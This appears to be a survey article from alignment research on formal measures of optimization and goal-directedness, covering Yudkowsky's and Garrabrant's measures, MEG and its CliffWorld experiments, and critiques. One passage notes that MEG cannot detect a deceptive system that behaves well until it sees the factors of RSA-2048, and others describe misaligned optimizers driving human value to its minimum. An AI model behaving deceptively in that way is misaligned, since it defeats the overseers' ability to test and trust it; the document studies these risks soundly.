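The seventh desideratum, an informal one, is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". The invented outcome is an example of weirdness. To be interesting, a measure should offer insights that are hard to get by thinking about utility functions directly. In particular, it shouldn't be expected utility under another name.

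### What the six formal desiderata leave

Proposition 1 of the post shows that a measure satisfies all six only if it has the form

score = c × (expected utility of the result − expected utility of the default)

where c is a positive number that can depend on the default and the utilities but not on the result. Conversely, any measure of this form satisfies all six if c adjusts to the units of utility and varies continuously.

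The proof starts from convex-linearity. Every result is a lottery over single outcomes, so its score is the average of the scores those outcomes would get if they were certain. The scores of single outcomes therefore act as a utility function, and strict monotonicity ensures that this function ranks all lotteries the same way as the original utility function. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two such functions can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The factor is c, and the constant must make the default score zero, which gives the subtraction in the formula. The invariance conditions ensure that every equivalent version of the utilities leads to the same score.

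So the six desiderata almost single out a formula, as Shannon's did, but the seventh was meant to exclude that formula. The post presents this as "moderately strong evidence" against finding an interesting measure that satisfies the other six. It isn't a full impossibility proof, because nobody has proved that every choice of c is boring.

The formal list also needs a small repair, because its six conditions are inconsistent unless we exclude the case where the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Suppose we halve all the utilities repeatedly. By scaling invariance, the score stays the same while the utilities approach zero. In the limit, all results have the same expected utility, so the score must be zero. By continuity, the score must then have been zero all along, which contradicts strict monotonicity. Once we exclude complete indifference, one measure that satisfies all six conditions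 is the gain in expected utility divided by the gap between the best and worst utilities.

The list has no counterpart to Shannon's requirement that independent amounts add up. The post suggests looking for one, for example that the optimization from a first distribution to a third should equal the optimization from the first to the second plus that from the second to the third. But adding this condition to the other six would force c to be the same for every default, leaving even less room for an interesting measure.

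### Where Yudkowsky's measure fails

Yudkowsky's measure satisfies both invariance conditions because it doesn't depend on the sizes of utilities. It is also convex-linear once we average it over outcomes. It fails the other three formal desiderata. The post again uses three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, to show that the measure isn't monotonic.

One action makes the middle outcome certain. The default does at least that well with probability 2/3, so the action scores −log₂(2/3) = 0.58 bits. Another action leads to the worst or the best outcome with equal probability. The worst outcome scores 0 bits because every outcome is at least as good, and the best scores −log₂(1/3) = 1.58 bits, so the average is 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher than the certain outcome even though its expected utility is lower (2 versus 3).

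Doing nothing has an expected utility of 2.33 and an average score of 0.72 bits. So, even more oddly, making the middle outcome certain achieves less than doing nothing by Yudkowsky's measure, while the gamble achieves more.

This happens because averaging the bits treats them as utilities. The three outcomes score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, so the step from middle to best counts for more than the step from worst to middle. With the stated utilities, the step from middle to best counts for much less.

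### Garrabrant's proposal

The post's own candidate came from Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, and it gives up convex-linearity. It begins with a measure of disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the probabilities of outcomes for better or worse, and uses KL divergence for this. An action's score is the smallest disturbance of the default that would lead to a result at least as good:

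score = the least KL(default‖Q), over all distributions Q with at least the result's expected utility

An action that changes a lot scores low if a smaller change would have been as good. In the example, making the middle outcome certain rules out the other two. But we can reach the same expected utility of 3 by changing the probabilities from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The KL divergence of this change from the default is 0.14 bits, and no smaller change is enough, so the action scores 0.14.

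For results worse than the default, the post reverses the procedure: the penalty is the smallest disturbance that would make the result as good as the default. The table shows the scores in the example.

| Result | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's measure (bits) | Gain divided by gap between best and worst | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
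| Even gamble between worst and best | 2 | 0.79 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Best outcome for certain | 4 | 1.58 | 0.42 | Infinite |

Garrabrant's measure gets the order right. The infinite score arises because KL(default‖Q) is infinite whenever Q rules out something the default allows. Swapping the two distributions would give the best outcome a score of 1.58 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's measure.

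The drawback of giving up convex-linearity is that a distribution's score is no longer an average of scores for single outcomes. This is like having Shannon's entropy without his measure of the information in a single event. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely. Raising the chance of the better one from 50% to 75% scores 0.21 bits, but raising it half as far, to 62.5%, scores only 0.05 bits.

Proposition 2 of the post states that the measure satisfies the other five formal desiderata, but strict monotonicity fails for losses. Suppose the outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 100, and the default has an expected utility of 2. A certain 1 is better than a gamble with a 0.9% chance of 100 and otherwise 0, since the gamble's expected utility is 0.9. But the certain 1 gets a penalty of about 0.015 bits, while the gamble gets at most 0.006. The gamble's penalty is smaller because it already gives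 the outcome worth 100 some probability, so it needs less change to match the default's expected utility. The post's proof covers only gains in detail, treating losses as similar. A variant in a footnote avoids the problem by setting the penalty at the smallest disturbance of the default that would do as badly.

### Difficulty and desirability

One commenter doubted two of the desiderata. Suppose you want money, and a menial job would pay more than robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. Under strict monotonicity, taking the job counts as more optimization than the robbery, even though the robbery is harder to pull off. Another person accepted the point but replied that perhaps we only want to credit useful optimization, and a robbery that earns little is not very impressive, however hard it was. The same person later suggested that both desiderata about expected utility could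 probably be dropped if someone had a conceptual argument about what to measure instead.

Yudkowsky's measure has a similar problem. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores vastly more bits. In 2008 another reader had compared a landscape with one hill to a landscape with many. Finding the highest point is harder among many hills because a climber can get stuck on a lower one, but the score is the same if the landscapes are the same size. Yudkowsky answered that effort depends on who is searching, and that a measure of how impressive a solution is would have to be more complicated.

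These examples suggest that "how much optimization" can mean at least two things, either how far up the ranking the world moved or how hard it was to move it there. Carnap found the same kind of ambiguity in "confirm". *Optimisation Measures* bases its desiderata on the first meaning without separating the two beforehand. The post comes close to this diagnosis at the end, where it asks whether the search should have begun with clear uses for the measure instead of the analogy with Shannon. It also asks whether utility functions might already be the True Name of optimization, in Wentworth's sense.

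### Rankings or utilities

In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Altair rejects the assumption that optimization requires a measure of how much better one state is than another. He describes it as a system moving up an ordering of its states. In his view, only agents need utilities, because they have to choose between uncertain prospects. Suppose the states run from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent choosing between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E, can't decide without utilities. Natural selection involves no such choice, because mutations just happen and some of the organisms die.

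On this view, the three-outcome example is only a weak objection to Yudkowsky's measure, because strict monotonicity is not a fair requirement. In the same draft, Altair extends the measure by taking the difference in bits between a system's earlier and later states. This avoids the original measure's odd result that even a middling state has about one bit. In a companion piece, *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), he also subtracts the average change over many possible starting points, to exclude what usually happens anyway.

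Mateusz Bagiński replied in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) that rankings contain too little information for most real settings. To compare two agents whose actions have uncertain effects, we have to average over the possible outcomes, and a ranking gives us no quantities to average. We could average Altair's bits instead, but then we are using them as values for the outcomes, and the best optimizer is the agent that maximizes the expected number of bits. Even without uncertainty, a ranking of states doesn't determine whether a system that gets worse for a while and then recovers has optimized more than one that improves slowly throughout.

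Altair has an answer to part of this. He works with deterministic systems, where each state has only one future, so there is nothing to average. He judges a system by its latest state because earlier ones no longer matter. This makes his position consistent, but it limits the measure's usefulness for comparing AI systems, whose effects are nearly always uncertain.

### Choosing the default

All these measures compare what happened with a default, and Abram Demski argues in *Meaning & Agency* (2023) that the default can't be specified without already knowing where the agent is. He uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving you to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where you can predict the arrival but not the turns. To measure the friend's optimization power, we compare the arrival with what would happen if the car turned at random. But you actually believe the car will reach the airport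 whichever way it turns at the next junction, because you know the friend is trying to get there.

The default therefore has to come from a version of your beliefs that leaves out the friend's aims but keeps everything else, such as the roads and how the car works. People can often do this in their heads. Demski suspects that a written procedure would need a part that detects agents to determine what to leave out. If so, the measure could check agents we have already found but couldn't help us find them. This matters most for neural networks, where the main difficulty is finding an unknown optimizer.

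Altair's rocket example shows how much depends on the default. A rocket brings samples back from another planet. If the default spreads the samples evenly over all the space between the two planets, their arrival on Earth is very surprising. It is less surprising if the default includes only places the rocket's fuel could take it, and less surprising still if it includes only orbits that pass through the launch site. Altair accepts that there is no single objective answer, and considers optimization meaningful only relative to some expectation. A commenter objected that nothing would then be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. Altair replied that knowledge makes the result less surprising to that person but doesn't make the system less of an optimizer, because the measure always assumes that no optimizer is present. Demski says we don't know how to write down that assumption.

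Demski's alternative uses an observer's honest beliefs, so the observer doesn't have to imagine the world without the agent. Alice regards Bob as optimizing for some goal if, on learning his choice, she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. This test gives only a yes or no, so Demski suggested a way to rank agents. Carol is stronger than Bob if Alice would still follow Carol after learning Bob's choice, but would not still follow Bob after learning Carol's.

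A commenter showed that this doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose you have to guess a hidden coin flip with help from Xavier, Yves and Zoe (the comment uses letters instead of names). Yves is wrong a quarter of the time and Zoe one time in a hundred. Xavier knows nothing about the coin, but he says 1 when Zoe is wrong and 0 otherwise. If you hear Xavier and Yves, you follow Yves, and if you hear Yves and Zoe, you follow Zoe. But if you hear Xavier and Zoe, you do the opposite of what Zoe says whenever Xavier says 1. So Zoe ranks above Yves and Yves above Xavier, yet Zoe doesn't rank above Xavier. Demski, who had written that he expected the ranking to be consistent but hadn't checked, accepted the counterexample.

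### Work since 2023

Work on the impossibility result was paused, and others were invited to take over. Dovetail still describes the terminology as unsettled. Like Altair, the group measures optimization in bits, and it reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.

*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) applies Shannon's method to a related quantity, the value of how an agent divides a limited resource, such as money or computing time, among several goals. Three axioms, with some mild technical conditions, imply that this value follows a logarithmic law, unique up to the choice of unit. This is the kind of uniqueness hoped for in the 2023 posts. However, the result doesn't settle how to measure optimization, because it concerns the value of a division of resources and one of its axioms is diminishing returns.

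Other recent papers don't measure optimization. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a very capable agent with an imperfect objective brings about disaster, whereas a suitably limited one does good. The bits they count are information about the designer's preferences. Their default is defined precisely, as the best performance possible for a policy with no information about either its environment or those preferences. Demski's objection doesn't apply to their model, because it separates the agent from its environment at the outset.

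*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, Dovetail, 2026) treats optimizing power as an input. It defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a power level k, a utility function and a default distribution, and returns a new distribution. The rule must leave the default unchanged at k = 0, and expected utility must never fall as k rises. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability must move to states close to the best, and expected utility must approach its maximum. One such rule multiplies each state's default probability by e^(k × utility) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

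The paper illustrates the definition with a railway example. An agent sets two switches at a junction, and people assign the four possible settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. The agent agrees about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1. If all four settings start out equally likely and the agent follows the rule above, the expected value to people is 0.5 at k = 0, about 0.26 at k = 10, and below 0.01 at k = 50. The paper proves a more general result for worlds with finitely many states, where people rate some states above others but none as perfect. If an agent can pass training while disagreeing with people about even one state, some agent that passes will drive the expected value to people to its minimum as k grows.

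This definition does better on usability than the earlier measures, since Cross and colleagues use it as a premise in their theorems. But k has no unit. If we replace k with k² in any optimizer, all four properties still hold, so k = 10 in one optimizer can't be compared with k = 10 in another. The theorems don't require such comparisons, because they concern only what happens as k grows without limit.

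## Measuring goal-directedness

Yudkowsky's measure and its successors score outcomes against a default, whereas a measure of goal-directedness scores behaviour. It should show how far a goal explains what a mouse, a chess program or a language model does in the situations it meets. Behaviour can be goal-directed and still have little effect on the outcome. For example, a beginner at chess plays to win but has almost no effect on the result against a strong opponent.

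### Every policy maximizes some utility function

Rohin Shah showed in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that every policy maximizes the expected value of some utility function, so defining a system with a goal as one that does this excludes nothing. For any policy, one can write a utility function that gives 1 whenever the system takes the action the policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy gets 1 at every step, and any other policy gets less. Under this definition, a robot that only twitches has a goal, and so does a rock that lies still.

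Shah was answering the argument that very capable AI agents should look to us like expected-utility maximizers, which many people think are dangerous. The argument relies on theorems implying that an agent whose choices don't fit expected-utility theory follows a strategy that some other strategy beats, a mistake very capable agents should avoid. Shah replied that the danger comes from goal-directed behaviour in the everyday sense, which the theorems don't imply, since the twitching robot satisfies them too.

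Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes what follows from this. Other critics pointed out that developers grade AI systems on results, so training would remove a preference for one exact sequence of twitches. The definition still needs some limit on which utility functions count as goals, because both replies are about which systems people are likely to end up with.

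The theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* needs that limit. It assigns values only to the final state and sets the reward at every earlier step to zero. If we could choose the earlier rewards freely, any policy would again be optimal for some choice of them.

### Five tests from the literature

In 2021 three alignment researchers went through the writing on goal-directedness, including work from philosophy and neuroscience, and extracted five tests for any proposed definition:

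- Goals: the definition must not count every utility function as a goal.
- Explanation: the definition should provide a way to explain behaviour by goals. The more goal-directed a system is, the better this explanation should predict its behaviour compared with a mechanical one.
- Generalization: more goal-directed systems should adapt better when their environment changes.
- Far-sightedness: more goal-directed systems should take account of consequences further in the future.
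- Competence: a system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but more goal-directed systems should pursue it more efficiently.

The generalization test has the longest history. For more than fifty years, psychologists have contrasted goal-directed behaviour with habits, which are quick and take little effort but fail when circumstances change. The far-sightedness test comes almost entirely from alignment research, where the main fear is systems with long-term plans.

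The reviewers presented these as intuitions they had found, without endorsing all of them. One reader objected to the method, giving priority to what Carnap called fruitfulness. This reader wanted to start from the arguments for AI risk and look for a definition that makes them valid, and held that the arguments are wrong if no such definition exists. The reviewers, who gave priority to Carnap's criterion of similarity, answered that it would be hard to prove that none exists, and that a definition close to what people already mean would at least test the arguments fairly.

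One proposal they considered promising came from Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, who addresses vacuity by penalizing complexity. In her definition, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function and a set of prior beliefs such that every policy that does at least as well takes at least g more bits to describe than the utility function and beliefs together. Shah's construction gives a g of roughly zero at best, because his utility function contains the whole policy and so takes about as many bits to describe as the policy does. The definition is hard to use, however, because no program can compute the length of the shortest description in general.

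### Goals as a tool of prediction

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett took a different approach, distinguishing three stances we can take towards a system. From the physical stance, we predict a chess computer's moves by following the electricity through its circuits. From the design stance, we assume its parts work as designed. From the intentional stance, we assume it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose sensible moves. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals to the extent that the intentional stance helps us predict it. By this standard even a thermostat has beliefs and goals, although it has little behaviour to predict.

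Shah's utility function doesn't help anyone taking the intentional stance, because we have to know every action in advance to write it down. But Dennett never said exactly how much the stance has to improve predictions, and people take it readily. Users grew attached to ELIZA, an early chat program, even though it worked in an extremely simple way, by picking out keywords and turning people's statements into questions.

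*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), a spotlight paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, turned Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it, we start with a causal model, pick one or more variables as the system's decisions, and propose a utility function that the system might be pursuing. MEG measures how accurately that utility function predicts the decisions, compared with guessing at random.

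### How MEG works

A utility function alone doesn't predict behaviour, because an agent can pursue the same goal well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore model the agent separately at each level of success. For each achievable expected utility, they take the policy with the highest entropy among those that achieve exactly that much. This is the most random policy at that level of success, so it adds no assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and degree of success. Together these policies form the maximum entropy policy set.

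The score of a policy π is the accuracy of the best predictor in this set, minus the accuracy of a uniform guess:

MEG(π) = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here q is a model from the set, d is a decision, s is what the system observes before deciding, and n is the number of available actions. E is the average over the situations and decisions that π produces, and the sum is over all the decisions in a run. Logarithms are natural, so dividing a score by 0.69 converts it to bits.

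The running example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is at the left or right end with equal probability, and the mouse can see which end. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the proposed utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

For a single decision like this, every model in the set gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The number β, called the rationality parameter, is 0 for an agent that acts at random and rises towards infinity for one that always picks the best action. The model's probability of going towards the cheese is

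e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. This model predicts the mouse best. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, and a uniform guess gets log(1/2) = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is predictable with certainty in the limit of infinite β, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. In bits, the two mice score 0.28 and 1.

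Being predictable isn't enough for a high MEG score. A third mouse always turns left, wherever the cheese is. An observer who knows this habit can predict the mouse perfectly, but one who knows only about the cheese can't do better than guess, so the mouse's score for cheese is 0.

We often don't know which utility function to propose. MEG then takes the highest score over a class of them, such as every utility function that depends only on certain target variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the only three possibilities that matter are preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and being indifferent.

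### What can be proved about the measure

MacDermott and colleagues stated three desiderata and proved that MEG satisfies them:

- Invariance: multiplying the utilities by any number except zero, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged.
- Bounds: the score is never negative and never exceeds the sum of log n over all decisions. It is zero for a policy that acts uniformly at random, and reaches the maximum if the policy is the only optimal one or the only worst one.
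- No goal without influence: if the decisions have no causal path to the utility, the score is zero.

The first property separates MEG from the method it adapts, Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy framework for inferring people's goals from their behaviour. If we put a utility function directly into Ziebart's formula, with β fixed at 1, doubling the utilities improves the average log-probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse wanted the cheese more. MEG searches over all values of β, so doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the log-probability unchanged.

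An earlier version of the paper had a faulty proof of the second property. A forum reader from outside the team read the proof line by line and noticed that the argument for the lower bound couldn't be right, because a prediction can be arbitrarily bad. A model that gives probability 0 to something the mouse does gets a log-probability of minus infinity. One author agreed that the proof was "nonsense", thought the proposition was still true, and replaced the proof. The new proof uses the fact that the uniformly random policy is always in the maximum entropy policy set, since no policy with the same expected utility is more random. The best model in the set must therefore do at least as well as a uniform guess, so the score is at least zero. The mistake didn't affect the definition.

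MacDermott and colleagues also proved a theorem about instrumental goals, which are things an agent wants for the sake of something else. If a set of intermediate variables carries all the influence of a system's decisions on some later target, the system scores at least as highly for those variables as for the target. For example, anyone whose actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to follow a system's effects arbitrarily far into the future to find evidence of a goal. This makes the measure easier to use, but it also means that a high score for tomorrow doesn't show whether a system is far-sighted.

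### A function of expected utility

The algorithm for computing MEG works on Markov decision processes, in which each state depends only on the previous state and action. For a given utility function, it raises β if the model's expected utility is below the policy's, lowers β if it is above, and stops when the two match.

This has a large consequence. At β = 0 every policy scores zero, and as β changes, the prediction improves at a rate equal to the policy's expected utility minus the model's. Nothing else about the policy enters the calculation, so two policies with the same expected utility always have the same MEG for that utility function. Among policies that do better than chance, a higher expected utility always means a higher score. (The author who corrected the proof recalled a property like this in the same discussion, but hadn't worked it out.)

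For a single decision, the score is also the smallest KL divergence from random action needed to achieve the policy's expected utility. This is close to Garrabrant's measure of optimization, except that the two distributions are swapped, actions replace outcomes, and the default is acting at random. MEG therefore shares some of that measure's advantages, including that it doesn't depend on the units of utility. It is also open to an objection that the 2023 posts on optimization raised against their own formula: once someone has fixed the utility function and the environment, a measure of this kind is expected utility on a different scale.

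MEG is more informative when the utility function is unknown, because it compares different explanations of the behaviour. The score is high only if the behaviour seems unlikely to be an accident under some utility function in the class.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, there is a 30% chance that wind pushes it up an extra square. The goal square gives a reward of +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

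Each policy received two scores. The first used the environment's actual reward as the utility function. The second used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy. One experiment extended the goal region from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each version. The other varied how often an otherwise optimal policy acted at random.

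| Policy | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 30% of the time | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random 70% of the time | 0.003 | 0.10 |
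| Random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The results broadly match intuition. Policies that act at random more often look less goal-directed. Larger goal regions mostly lower the score for the actual reward, because more policies would succeed by accident. The second score stays high for larger goal regions because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it well.

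MacDermott and colleagues write that the score for the actual reward decreased as the task became easier, but it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 between three goal squares and four. The calculation for a given utility function involves no randomness, so noise can't explain the rise. With one goal square, the highest score found across a flexible class of utility functions is also lower than the score for the actual reward (34.3 against 37.8). The actual reward belongs to that class, so the true maximum can't be lower than its score, and the search evidently stopped at a worse utility function. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm gives only a lower bound.

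A policy that acts at random a tenth of the time scores only 2.4 for the actual reward but 26.1 for the best utility function found. The first score is probably so low because it depends only on expected utility, which an occasional random step next to a cliff greatly reduces. A utility function that penalizes the cliff less can still predict most of the policy's moves. An evaluator who tested only the actual reward would conclude that this agent barely has a goal.

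### Where the verdicts go wrong

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it, because multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change the score. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it. The forum reviewer liked it too, because a superintelligence that worked against human values would get a high score with respect to them, just as an aligned one would. For anyone who wants to distinguish the two cases, MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative sign to the scores of policies that do worse than random. Multiplying the utilities by a constant then leaves the score unchanged only if the constant is positive.

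Choosing the target variables is a harder problem. If they include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, and Shah's construction applies again. The mouse that always turns left scores 0 for cheese but 0.69 for turning left. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be pointless for the same reason. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing targets that exclude the actions, such as the states of the environment.

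Excluding the actions isn't always enough, because states can record them. Suppose the target is the complete sequence of squares visited in a maze without chance events, where each move leads to a different square. A utility function that rewards one exact route then singles out the moves that produce it, so any deterministic policy gets the maximum score. The class of utility functions has to be narrower, for instance limited to those that depend only on the final square. The definition leaves this choice to its user, so it satisfies the 2021 review's test about goals only if the user chooses well.

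The score also depends on the list of available actions. If the perfect mouse is given two more actions that never lead to cheese, such as standing still and grooming, it behaves exactly as before, but its score doubles from log 2 to log 4 (1.39). Flint's definition of an optimizing system had a similar weakness, since adding dummy variables to a system's description made the system look more powerful. Scores from different environments, or from different descriptions of the same environment, therefore can't be compared without some correction.

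MEG also scores behaviour only in the situations the system meets. Suppose a robot first chooses between two doors. One leads to a maze with 100 forks and a single correct route to an exit, and the other leads to a closed room where the robot can also make 100 choices, none of which matters. Two robots have identical programs for every fork in the maze, but one enters the maze and the other enters the room. For the goal of reaching the exit, the first robot gets the maximum score of 101 × 0.69, or about 70, and the second gets almost exactly 0. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nearly identical policies can have arbitrarily different scores. As a possible remedy, they suggest measuring behaviour under interventions, an idea from Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. As it stands, MEG fails the generalization test, and it can't detect the deceptive system that behaves well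 until it sees the factors of RSA-2048.

The forum reviewer made a related objection using a rock that happens to be the right size to seal a water bottle, an example similar to Filan's bottle cap. To find out whether the fit is an accident, we would have to change the size of the opening and see whether the rock adapts.

Finally, MEG compares the intentional stance with guessing, whereas Dennett compares it with other stances. Suppose a ball sits on a ridge that tips left or right at random, and the proposed goal is to reach the lower side. The ball always rolls downhill, so it scores 0.69, like the perfect mouse, even though mechanics predicts its motion just as well without reference to goals. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed a measure in 2018 that does compare two kinds of explanation. It calculates the probability that an observed path came from an "agent" with a goal rather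 than a "device" that follows a simple rule. In their toy environments, a device was the more probable explanation for running in circles, and an agent for going straight to a particular area.

### The missing cheese, the stone and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize MEG using three variations on the mouse example. The first has no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering about is indistinguishable from seeking cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so its best behaviour is again the same as random behaviour. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

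MEG already handles the first case. When there is no cheese, every policy has the same expected utility, so the maximum entropy policy set contains only the uniform policy and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard grant this in a footnote, but object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true but not a problem for MEG, because every behaviour's degree of goal-directedness is zero.

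The score is also zero in the black hole example, because the formula gives zero whenever all policies have the same expected utility, whether or not the causal diagram contains an arrow. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the property about causal influence covers this case, since the mouse's choice does lead to different states, which merely happen to have the same utility. The score would change only if the utility function distinguished between those states, for example by how long the fall takes.

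The stone is more troublesome than they suggest. They accept that the property about causal influence may already cover it, and it does if the model gives the stone no options. But suppose someone models it with the same three options as an animal: going left, going right and staying put. The stone always stays put and never gets the cheese. The best predictor is a model that avoids the cheese, which divides its probability equally between staying put and walking the wrong way. The score is

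log(1/2) − log(1/3) = log(3/2) = 0.41

which is more than twice the score of the mouse that finds the cheese four times in five. The negative sign for policies that do worse than random would turn this into −0.41, so the stone would count as moderately opposed to cheese. To get the right answer we have to know beforehand that a stone doesn't choose, which is part of what a measure of goal-directedness should help us find out.

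### Whether an objective measure exists

Rajcic and Søgaard have broader objections that don't depend on these cases. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or relief from hunger. Someone who wins a tennis match may have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can always add another condition to a description of a goal, and they see no general way to decide which version is right.

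MEG gives a partial answer. Its scores can differ between two versions of a goal when the environment separates them. With four goal squares in CliffWorld, the optimal policy scored 18.9 for the official goal and 35.4 for the best alternative, because it only ever aimed at the nearest squares. But if the two versions always coincide in an environment, behaviour there can't distinguish them. Developers have the same difficulty telling a network that aims for a maze's exit from one that aims for the green arrow marking it.

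Their next objection concerns settings with several agents. Suppose two mice move simultaneously, and each tries to take the other's decision into account. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which the kind of causal model behind MEG doesn't allow. Game theory has ways to handle such loops, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A modeller could score the first mouse by treating the second as part of the environment, with fixed habits, but the score would leave out any attempt to bluff or outguess a rival. This limitation matters for AI systems that work with people and with each other.

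Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would rather observe how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic multi-agent simulations.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating MEG as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and they warn that a low score may only mean that we measured the wrong ones. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful tools in suitable settings. Two people who agree on the variables, the available actions and the class of utility functions will calculate the same MEG, which is a fairly strong kind of objectivity. But they have no rule for reaching that agreement, and the example of the stone shows that a choice that seems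 harmless can determine the result.

### Unwilling or unable

In 2025, Tom Everitt, one of the four people behind MEG, published a study with other colleagues that takes a different approach to measuring goal-directedness in large language models. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the researchers first estimate a model's capabilities in controlled settings. They then calculate the best performance possible with those capabilities and compare it with the model's actual performance on a whole task. The comparison measures the model's tendency to use the abilities it has.

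MEG can't easily make that distinction, because its score for a given goal depends only on expected utility. Suppose one mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is right only 80% of the time. Another has a perfect nose but goes the wrong way 20% of the time. Both get the cheese equally often, so both score 0.19. By the 2025 approach, the first mouse is fully goal-directed and the second is not. A modeller could get a similar result from MEG by adding the unreliable scent to the causal model as the mouse's observation. Following the scent would then be the only optimal policy, and the first mouse would score 0.69. But the modeller would need to know how accurate the mouse's nose is, which is the kind of capability the 2025 method estimates first.

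The change of method also avoids two practical obstacles to calculating MEG, which requires running different policies in the environment and may be intractable when there are many variables. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera similarly call the most rigorous definitions difficult to compute in real-world settings. They look for signs of goal-directedness by training classifiers on the internal activity of models that had learned from different kinds of reward.

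Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will work either, because very different internal states can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. A classifier given only a network's weights couldn't identify which task the network had learned. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, because they used activity instead of weights and because sorting points is not a clear case of pursuing a goal.

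MacDermott and colleagues had planned to look inside networks by scoring an agent against utility functions that take its hidden activity as input. The 2026 Dovetail paper on imperfect alignment uses the exponential rule at the centre of MEG as its example of an optimizer, with k in place of β, but it takes k as given and doesn't estimate it from behaviour.

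## Defining an agent by how it adapts

MEG scores a system's behaviour only in the situations it actually meets. Under an earlier definition, from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow very well, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

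The same reasoning excludes Filan's counterexamples to the definition of an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps its shape when someone widens the bottle's neck, and a liver would still break down toxins even if healthy people started earning less than sick ones.

### Variables and their mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues make the definition precise with the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. An ordinary causal model of one run has three variables, called object-level variables: the direction the mouse chooses, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The direction affects the position, and the position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese.

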